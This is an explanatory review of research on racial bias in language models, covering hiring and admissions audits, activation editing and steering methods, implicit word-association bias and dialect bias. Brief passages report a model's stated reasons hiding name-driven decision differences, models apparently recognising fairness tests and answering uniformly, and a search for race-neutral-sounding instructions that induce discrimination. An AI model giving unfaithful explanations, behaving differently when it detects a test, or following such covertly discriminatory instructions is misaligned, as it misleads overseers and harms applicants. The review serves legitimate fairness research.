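Gemma accepted White applicants most often, while Llama accepted Asian applicants most often and White applicants least often. The favoured group also depended on how the prompt indicated an applicant's race. When Nguyen and Tan stated the race in the admissions prompt, Gemma accepted 18.75% of White applicants, 57.00% of Black applicants and 70.75% of Latino applicants.

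Llama has a slightly higher BiasScore than Gemma, although its admissions rates vary less between groups (by up to 5.5 percentage points, compared with 12.25 for Gemma). This is possible because BiasScore does not measure the gap between groups' acceptance rates. Changing the name must often have changed Llama's decision, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be due to the particular names rather than to race. Comparing two names from the same group would show how many, but the score does not include this comparison.

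The results also do not show how common such bias is, because Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that produced it. They report that the models sometimes accepted everyone, rejected everyone or showed no bias when the prompts were worded differently. The prompts they kept told Gemma that the university accepted only 1% of applicants, and told Llama not to be too harsh because the company was hiring many people.

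### Instructions not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, which Nguyen and Tan did by adding one sentence to the end of each prompt. The table gives the BiasScore, with the percentage-point change in the overall acceptance rate in brackets.

| Added sentence | Gemma, admissions | Gemma, hiring | Llama, admissions | Llama, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 | 14.20 | 26.79 |
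| Do not discriminate | 19.60 (−25) | 20.34 (−20) | 0.87 (+47) | 1.79 (+30) |
| Discrimination is illegal and unethical | 23.07 (−13) | 20.63 (−36) | 0.05 (+48) | 1.30 (+30) |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.00 (−55) | 0.00 (−64) | 16.52 (+28) | 0.65 (+30) |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.49 (−52) | 0.00 (−64) | 0.00 (+48) | 0.60 (+30) |

Simply asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its BiasScore in both tasks and more than doubled it in hiring. Where the scores were low, Gemma rejected almost every applicant and Llama accepted almost every one. A model that ignores qualifications in this way treats all races equally but is useless for selection, so Nguyen and Tan report the change in acceptance rate next to the BiasScore.

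These models are very small by current standards, and small models often follow instructions poorly. In earlier tests on larger models, similar sentences nearly removed racial bias, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for simple prompts.

### Finding a race subspace by swapping activations

Nguyen and Tan then looked for the part of the activations that carries the applicant's race. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from pairs of applicants. One pair consisted of Scott, who had a grade average of 3.46 and eight clubs, and Deandre, who had an average of 1.61 and no clubs. The search has three steps:

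1. Give the model Scott's qualifications under Deandre's name and record its decision.
2. Run the two original profiles through the model. At one layer and one token, replace the part of Scott's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of Deandre's.
3. Adjust the subspace until the decision after the swap matches the decision in step 1 for as many pairs as possible.

If $H(t)$ is Scott's activation, $H(s)$ is Deandre's and $P_R$ is the projection onto the subspace, the swap produces

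$$H(t)'=(I-P_R)\,H(t)+P_R\,H(s)$$

Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, one for race and one for qualifications. If Scott's were (6, 3) and Deandre's (4, 1), the swap would give (4, 3), which combines Scott's qualifications with the race suggested by Deandre's name.

The swap worked best at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In new pairs, Gemma's decision after the swap matched its decision with the changed name in 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Llama reached about 72%, so its subspace captured the effect of the name less well.

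Gemma's subspace has 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and Llama's has 1,000 of 3,072. By comparison, LEACE, the one-step projection method described earlier, removes at most three directions for four groups. A subspace of 500 dimensions probably contains much besides race.

### Averaging worked better than deletion

Nguyen and Tan used the subspace in two ways. Race averaging takes the part of each applicant's activation that lies in the subspace and replaces it with the average over applicants of all races. Race projection deletes that part, as the projection methods for BERT do. In the example with two coordinates, averaging turns (6, 3) and (4, 1) into (5, 3) and (5, 1), and projection turns them into (0, 3) and (0, 1). Both methods remove the difference in race, but projection leaves a value of 0, which may never occur when the model is used normally.

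The table again gives the BiasScore and the change in acceptance rate.

| Change to the activations | Gemma, admissions | Gemma, hiring | Llama, admissions | Llama, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 | 14.20 | 26.79 |
| Race averaging | 5.75 (+5) | 5.31 (+2) | 9.58 (+1) | 37.84 (−13) |
| Race projection | 2.60 (+8) | 0.00 (−64) | 9.48 (−13) | 0.00 (−69) |
| Projection of a random subspace | 0.00 (−55) | 0.00 (−64) | 1.10 (−52) | 0.00 (−69) |

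Projection cut Gemma's BiasScore in admissions by 80.8%, but it made the model reject every job applicant. Deleting a random subspace of the same size also made it reject every applicant, which suggests that the number of dimensions deleted caused the damage, rather than their content. Averaging was safer and reduced Gemma's score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring.

Averaging was less successful with Llama. In admissions, it lowered the score by about a third, but White applicants went from having the lowest acceptance rate to having the highest. In hiring, it increased the bias. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83.00% to 19.75%, while the rate for White applicants rose from 50.00% to 84.50%.

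### The subspace rarely worked with other prompts

If a model represents race the same way for every task, a subspace learned from one prompt should reduce bias in other prompts. Nguyen and Tan tested this by applying Gemma's admissions subspace in three new settings.

In hiring, averaging lowered the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 and changed the acceptance rate by only four percentage points. This was the best result, but deleting a random subspace also lowered the score, to 3.95. When the profiles were bulleted lists instead of sentences, averaging lowered the score from 9.50 to 3.11, but only by reducing the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole activation instead of just the race subspace did about as well (5.05).

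Results also depended on the direction of transfer. A subspace learned from bulleted lists did reduce bias in ordinary sentences, from 10.94 to 6.44, with almost no change in acceptance. Nguyen and Tan call this puzzling. The admissions subspace made Llama hire every applicant.

### Company details bring bias back in larger models

Karvonen and Marks tested four open models with 12 to 27 billion weights, as well as commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results average over all four.

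With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, since the racial gap in interview rates was under two percentage points in every open model. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to explain briefly before answering removed these gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

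The gaps reached 12 points across the experiments and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description includes passages about people from varied backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour minorities. However, the gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed those passages, and also appeared with a description of the company Palantir. It is still unknown why the gaps favour these groups.

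The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions about 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. In one example, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, although their résumés were otherwise identical. It noted a background in government work and a poorly presented résumé for both candidates, but described these as minor issues for Williams and as reasons to reject Baker.

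### Moving race to a neutral midpoint

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing. Like a projection, it removes differences along a direction, but it sets everyone to a midpoint instead of zero. The method has four steps, which they carried out separately at each layer and for both race and gender:

1. **Mean difference.** Run texts about people from two groups through the model and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
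2. **Whitening.** Divide each coordinate of the difference by its usual spread, $\sigma$, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. **Midpoint.** Find the point halfway between the two averages along this direction, $b=\tfrac12(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u)$.
4. **Edit.** While the model runs, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint along $u$ and leave the rest of it unchanged:

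$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Suppose that, in one dimension, texts about White people average 6 and texts about Black people average 4. Applicants with values of 6.5 and 3.8 both move to the midpoint, 5, so the model can no longer distinguish them. Deleting the direction would also make them equal, but at 0, far from both averages.

Whitening has no effect in one dimension. With more dimensions, it gives less weight to coordinates that vary widely for unrelated reasons. If the groups differ by 10 in a coordinate with a spread of 100, and by 1 in another with a spread of 0.5, the whitened differences are 0.1 and 2. The second coordinate dominates the direction, although its raw difference was smaller.

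In early tests, setting the directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The affine edit, which sets them to the midpoint instead, left gaps that were usually below 1 percentage point and never above 2.5, even when the prompts included company details and selective hiring requirements.

Karvonen and Marks learned the directions from synthetic texts with names and explicit statements of race, not from résumés. They therefore also tested the edit on résumés without names, which indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory, and the edit greatly reduced this gap as well. A college also suggests other things, such as prestige, but the success of an edit based on race makes it more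 likely that race contributed to the gap.

The table shows the cost. MMLU is the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier, and the interview rates come from the prompts with realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
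| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability, but the smallest lost 3.7 points. Its interview rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain the whole increase. If two groups of equal size are 12 points apart, raising the lower one to match the higher increases the average by only 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

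### Why one method transferred and the other did not

The two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edited models | 2 and 3 billion weights | 12 to 27 billion weights |
| Part changed | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | one direction each for race and gender |
| Place of the change | last token, one layer | every token, every layer |
| Source of the directions | one prompt format and one family of decisions | synthetic texts about many kinds of decisions |
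| Aim of the search | reproduce the decision for a different name | find the average difference between groups |
| New value | average over applicants | midpoint between two groups |

Neither study varied these factors one at a time across new prompts, so the reason for the different results is unknown. Nguyen and Tan suggest that Llama's subspace transferred poorly because the model represents race weakly. Llama's lower accuracy after swapping fits this explanation, but Gemma's subspace also failed with bulleted lists.

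The data and objective of the search seem a more likely explanation. Texts about many kinds of decisions should average out the peculiarities of any one prompt, but Nguyen and Tan's search selected for any subspace that reproduced the right answers to a single prompt. At the last token, that subspace could have encoded how much a name helps an application in that format rather than the applicant's race, which would make it of little use for other prompts. Testing this would require applying each method to the other study's models and prompts.

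Karvonen and Marks compared only Black and White candidates, and their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. They tested the edit only on open models because outside researchers cannot edit the activations of closed commercial ones. Both methods assume that a model should ignore race, whereas some researchers want to make models more aware of it.

### Equal decisions can hide racial differences inside a model

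A model can also make equal decisions while its activations differ by race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, May 2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or White applicant. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Decisions differed within only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

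Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew in length from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations. Shifting the activations for approved White applicants towards the Black average in the middle layers turned almost all of their approvals into rejections. The reverse shift for approved Black applicants had little effect, and neither shift turned many rejections into approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was strongest for Black applicants instead.

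This shows the direction can change decisions, but not that the model normally uses it. The strongest push was 40 times the natural difference, which was about 1% of the size of an activation at the layers Tripathy and Buckmann checked, so the push was a large disturbance. As a control, they repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would make the comparison fairer.

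Their experiment with prompts is closer to real use. A second model searched for instructions that would lower approval for Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective instruction was to favour applicants whose "name and regional markers" suggested social credibility. With it, Gemma approved 37.6% of White applicants and 10.0% of Black applicants on new applications. The other three searches produced gaps of 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points. The 27.6-point gap arose partly because Gemma was following an instruction to judge names, but it shows that equal decisions under one prompt do little to guarantee equal decisions under another. Karvonen and Marks had found the same weakness by adding ordinary company details.

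### Carrying a race vector from one task to another

Another experiment tested whether a race vector learned in one prediction task would reduce bias in a different one. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, November 2026) used TabPFN, which has an architecture similar to a language model's but makes predictions from tables. One task was to estimate young children's risk of a urinary tract infection. The other was to predict which criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years, using the COMPAS dataset.

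Anderson and colleagues measured how much the predicted probability changed, on average, when a person's recorded race changed. They made one set of changed records by switching only the race. For a second set, a language model also adjusted any details it predicted would depend on race. For each set, they subtracted the changed records' activations from those of the originals and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran.

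The table gives the change in the effect of race, so a negative number is an improvement. The change in accuracy is in brackets, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Used on infections | Used on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Infections, only race switched | −0.154 (−5.5) | −0.089 (−4.3) |
| COMPAS, only race switched | −0.125 (−1.0) | +0.165 (−2.5) |
| Infections, record adjusted | −0.021 (0) | −0.018 (−2.0) |
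| COMPAS, record adjusted | −0.088 (0) | −0.046 (−0.6) |

Seven of the eight combinations reduced the effect of race, including all four in which the vector came from the other task. The exception was the vector learned by switching race in COMPAS records, which reduced the effect on the infections task but, strangely, increased it on COMPAS itself. At lower strengths, it had slightly reduced the effect on COMPAS. Anderson and colleagues suspect that changing race without changing related details, such as the number of earlier offences, produced unrealistic records. The vector from adjusted COMPAS records did reduce the effect on COMPAS, but that set was also smaller and filtered, so the comparison does not prove their explanation.

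They conclude that the model may represent race in the same way across tasks, but the evidence is thin. Switching off the layer they chose reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%, so most of the effect did not depend on that layer alone. They also did not try a random vector of the same length, a control that did nearly as well as the race subspace in one of Nguyen and Tan's transfer tests. Since TabPFN is not a language model, the result is at most a reason to try the same test on one.

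### Hiring audits in 2026

Newer audits mostly find small racial gaps in hiring decisions, and the gaps rarely favour White applicants. The largest audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings. The table shows some of the results. A positive gap means White names got more callbacks.

| Model | Gap in callbacks, points | Only the White name accepted | Only the Black name accepted |
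|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | 953 pairs | 443 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by slightly more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, though two of those results were weak. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' fairness training first overcorrected the bias and then became more balanced. This explanation is a guess, because they did not examine the training and had only one model from before 2024.

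The last two columns show that a small gap between groups can hide differences within pairs. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no gap, but it gave different answers to the two names in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5. These differences nearly cancelled out between the groups, so comparing callback rates does not reveal them, but Nguyen and Tan's BiasScore would count them.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no clear racial bias in five more recent models. It tested two open models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three closed ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect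 at least as large as any racial difference measured.

When candidates differed only in name, the models usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias, and they always ranked the candidates equally. When the candidates' profiles also differed in quality, only 2% of the descriptions mentioned such a test, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on those rankings. But their prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks had found large gaps only after adding realistic details. No one seems to have repeated that experiment with these newer models.

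Some reported gaps are statistical mistakes. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared scores across six groups. They at first judged the gap between the highest and lowest groups against the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which looked like substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, so chance could explain nearly all of it. After correcting for this, they found only a small effect in hiring, where names suggesting White men scored lowest.

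An audit's result can also depend on how it indicates race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several signals, including dialect and explicit statements of race. An audit that used only one signal disagreed with the majority about the direction of the racial gap in 32.4% of cases. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) combined names with other cues, such as club memberships and languages. The five mostly older models they tested consistently estimated higher salaries for men, but the racial differences varied from model to model.

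Bias can also enter before the hiring decision, when a model summarizes résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the candidate's name left the facts in the summaries largely the same but slightly altered the praise and criticism, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from these summaries, the variation made its decisions less stable but did not consistently harm one group, so an audit of average outcomes could miss the effect.

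Averages hid disparities in real hiring too. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed 4 million applications that one company's algorithms had assessed for 156 employers. Earlier research had found little harm to minorities when it pooled all of a company's data, but the team looked at each position separately. They found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications and 14.74% of Asian applicants' went to positions where the algorithms disadvantaged their group by the standards of US employment law. Because the applicants' qualifications differed, these figures do not isolate the effect of race as matched résumés do. They also do not show how a language model would perform in the same role.

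## Models trained to avoid racial bias that no longer notice race

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions by removing racial differences from a model's activations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead got a model to produce fewer stereotypes by making it notice race. They had found that a model trained to avoid bias often failed to recognise that "black" and "white" might refer to people.

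### Explicit and implicit bias

Alignment training teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. To measure its effect, Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before this training (the base model) and after it (the aligned model). They tested for three stereotypes, which link Black people with negative qualities, with guilt and with weapons.

An explicit prompt asks the model for its opinion, such as how far it agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Explicit bias is the share of these prompts on which the model endorses the stereotype, so the ideal is 0%.

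An implicit prompt contains two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and an instruction to "pick either black or white and write it after the word". The model may use each label only once, so it must pair one of them with "grenade". Implicit bias is the percentage of prompts on which the model pairs "black" with the negative word, and 50% means no preference.

The 9,232 prompts came in matched pairs, with the explicit and implicit versions as similar as possible in length, word order and content.

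| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, after an instruction to treat the words purely as colours | – | 93.6% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |

Alignment training removed most of the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. Some of the increase may come from better instruction-following, because a base model answers less consistently, which pulls its score towards 50%. In similar word tests by other researchers, the smallest models also tended to show the weakest associations. But better instruction-following cannot explain why the aligned model's score fell so far when the prompts used names.

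### Race or colour

Sun and colleagues attribute the results to the double meanings of "black" and "white". When a prompt is clearly about race, the aligned model represents it that way, and its safety training makes it avoid stereotypes. When the prompt is ambiguous, the model treats the words as colours, so the safety training has no effect and the model relies on the associations it learned from text.

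The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. Telling the model to think of colours hardly changed its answers, while using names brought the score down to 38.5%, below the 50% mark. This could mean that the model gave the negative word to the White name more often. The score could also include refusals, since the scoring rule gives a zero to every answer that does not show the bias.

The colour result also makes it unclear whether the test measures racial bias. If a model has been instructed to consider only colours, pairing "black" with "tragic" may reflect the colour's long association with mourning and darkness. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. The aligned model is heavily biased by that definition, but under a narrower one the test may mostly measure colour symbolism.

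### Evidence from activations

To see how a model represents the two words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. They worked with the smaller Llama 3 8B, in three steps:

1. Ask the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Take the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and put it in place of the placeholder's activation.
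3. Ask again and measure how much each probability has changed.

They averaged the changes over all the layers from which they took activations and called the difference the race-blind score:

$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{colour}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

For example, if the swap raises the probability of "colour" by 0.15 and lowers the probability of "race" by 0.05, the score is 0.20. A positive score means the activation suggests colour more than race.

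| Words in the prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same words, described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

On implicit prompts, the aligned model's score for "black" and "white" was almost the same as when the prompt described the words as colours. Names strongly suggested race. The base model's scores were all close to zero, so it favoured neither the racial meaning nor the colour meaning. Sun and colleagues also had the models describe their activations in words, and the aligned model mentioned race 74% less often than the base model on implicit prompts.

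The second half of the explanation, that recognising race triggers the model's safety training, has less support. The aligned 8B model had an explicit bias of 61.1%, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so the 8B model lacked the contrast between low explicit and high implicit bias that the experiment was meant to explain.

Another study suggests that recognising race is not always enough to prevent bias. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar word test about patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.997 for linking Black patients with words like "non-compliant" and White patients with words like "compliant". Confusion with colours can hardly explain this result, because the word "patients" leaves little doubt that the groups are people.

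### Strengthening race instead of removing it

If overlooking race causes the bias, making a model notice race should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this on the aligned 8B model in two ways.

The first method, steering, replaced the activations for "black" and "white" in implicit prompts with those recorded from the same words in the phrase "Race: black and white". This lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Bias fell most for weapons, from 90.0% to 57.5%, and least for guilt, from 100% to 82.5%. Steering worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32.

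They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, on 431 examples that used the two words ambiguously. Each example came with a response that treated the words as racial terms. The table shows the results, including a further test on BBQ's questions about Black and White people.

| Layers fine-tuned | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ | Failed to answer |
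|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 to 20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21 to 32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Fine-tuning the early layers gave the lowest implicit bias score, but the two fine-tuned versions are about equally far from the neutral score of 50%. A better reason to choose the early layers is that the model improved more on BBQ and still answered nearly all the questions. Fine-tuning every layer cut explicit bias to 0.5%, but that model failed to answer 16.8% of the time.

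The training examples explained what the words meant and also discussed discrimination. One response said that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement and corporate bias. The model may therefore have improved because it learned to talk about discrimination, rather than because it learned that the words can refer to race. Sun and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by fine-tuning a model on examples that identified the words as racial without mentioning unfair treatment, but they did not.

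### When to erase race and when to recognise it

When a model reads "black" as a colour, it still represents "black" and "white" differently, and it can still attach negative words to one of them. Erasing race would leave that difference in place, and might make the bias worse by removing the signal that triggers the model's caution. This is a prediction, because Sun and colleagues did not test an erasure method on their prompts. Their results do not show that erasing race is always a mistake.

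Erasing race makes more sense in hiring, because names already make race fairly clear and a model does not need to know an applicant's race to judge their experience. Noticing race may have caused some of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found, since their models favoured Black candidates. Llama's score of 38.5% with names also suggests a bias in the same direction.

The two approaches might also work together in different layers. Strengthening the model's representation of race helped most in the early layers, whereas Karvonen and Marks removed it from every layer. A model could perhaps represent race in its early layers, to help it detect racist requests, and have racial differences between applicants removed in later layers, before it reaches a decision. Neither study tested this combination. Recognising race this way would not require deliberately treating racial groups differently.

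### Dialect as a signal of race

A model can also respond to race when a text contains no racial word or name. African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writers were like. In one pair, the writer wakes from a bad dream and says either "I be so happy" or "I am so happy".

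The 12 models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in experiments with people since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

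GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions of African Americans when asked about them directly. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5 was much more positive about African Americans when asked directly, but its associations with African American English were not significantly different. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more prejudice based on dialect. As with the word-pairing test, alignment training improved the answers only when the subject was clearly race.

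### Models that drift into standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tested whether newer models continue a text in the dialect its writer used. It used a Gemini model to translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into Standard American English, then split both versions of each tweet in two. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters then chose between a continuation in each dialect. Despite the title, the main tests measure which continuation a model prefers, not whether it rewrites a user's text.

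After an opening in African American English, all six models assigned a higher probability to the continuation in standard English. When asked to choose, four of the six usually picked it, while Gemma-3 usually picked the matching dialect and DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference for standard English. Dialect also affected the sentiment labels models gave tweets. After the researchers filtered out tweets that translation might have distorted, 13% to 48% still got a different label in the other dialect.

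The proposed remedy is steering. The researchers subtracted the activations for standard sentences from those for the matching dialect sentences and averaged the differences over 7,000 pairs. This gave a dialect direction $\hat v_l$ for each layer $l$. They then picked the four layers that seemed to do most to make a model match the writer's dialect, and changed every activation $h_l$ in those layers:

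$$h'_l=h_l+\beta\,w_l\,\hat v_l$$

The weight $w_l$ is larger for more important layers, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. This strengthens a signal instead of deleting it, as the race activations did in the Llama experiment.

The table shows how often each model chose the continuation that matched an opening in African American English. The last column gives the equivalent figure for standard English after steering.

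| Model | No change | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering | Standard English, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
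| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 87.7% |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning or prompting in every model, and its effect on two tests of general ability was within the margin of error. An instruction without examples raised the match rate by only about 2 to 6 points. This test of prompting was unfair, because models were instructed to ignore dialect-specific wording but scored higher when they matched it.

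Much of the bias remained after steering. Every steered model matched standard English more often than African American English, by 6 to 38 percentage points. Between 14% and 37% of sentiment labels changed with the dialect, compared with 20% to 49% before. A measure based on the probabilities of the continuations fell by only 7% to 21%. Part of that measure may reflect rare spellings, which are less probable in any context.

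The match rates depend on where the researchers split the tweets. In an earlier test, moving the split to the middle raised Phi-4's rate from 40.1% to 60.1%, about as much as steering did. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all used the same split.

Human judgements provide better evidence. Three native speakers on the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which model was steered. They judged the steered continuation closer to the writer's dialect in 73.0% of judgements and the original closer in 9.8%. They flagged 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the originals as exaggerated.

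*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did not repeat the tests on jobs and criminal trials. A model could continue a text in fluent African American English and still judge the writer to be less intelligent. People also do not always want a model to match their dialect, and the paper cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when it does.

### Whether word associations predict decisions

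The Llama experiment tested how a model pairs words, which few people ask a chatbot to do. The results matter mainly if word pairing predicts how a model treats people, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of models, which found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's representations and bias in its applications. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared simple tests of gender bias with realistic writing tasks, such as bedtime stories. Across seven models, the simple tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased on the realistic tasks.

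Other researchers blame the way earlier studies measured bias. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that early studies mainly used static embeddings and tasks unlike the decisions people now use language models to make. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure before and after prompting and found that biases in a pretrained model can carry over to later tasks.

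The most direct support comes from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the word test that the Llama experiment adapted. The researchers asked GPT-4 to pair words and then make a related decision, such as which of two job candidates should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. A one-point rise in the association score, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so the word pairs may have influenced the decision. GPT-4 also showed less bias when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no.

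Jia and colleagues used the same approach for medical decisions and got the opposite result. In their figures, stronger associations predicted fewer discriminatory choices, although they state the reverse in their abstract. For race, a one-point rise in the association score cut the odds of a stereotyped decision to about a sixth (odds ratio 0.166). They suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training but subtler bias does not. Religion had a fairly weak association score (0.18) but the highest decision score (0.40), while social class had a strong association score (0.56) but the lowest decision score (0.12).

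The hiring audits described earlier are further evidence against a simple link between word-test results and hiring decisions. Word tests suggest strong prejudice against Black people, yet recent models rarely favour White applicants, even when they rank candidates against each other. Those audits mostly used names, which make race easier to recognise, so they do not rule out bias when the signal is less obvious, such as dialect.

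The best evidence that the remedy works beyond word associations is that biased BBQ answers fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. Sun and colleagues did not test whether making a model notice race also improves its decisions about job applicants, patients or defendants.

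## What happens to other attributes when one is debiased

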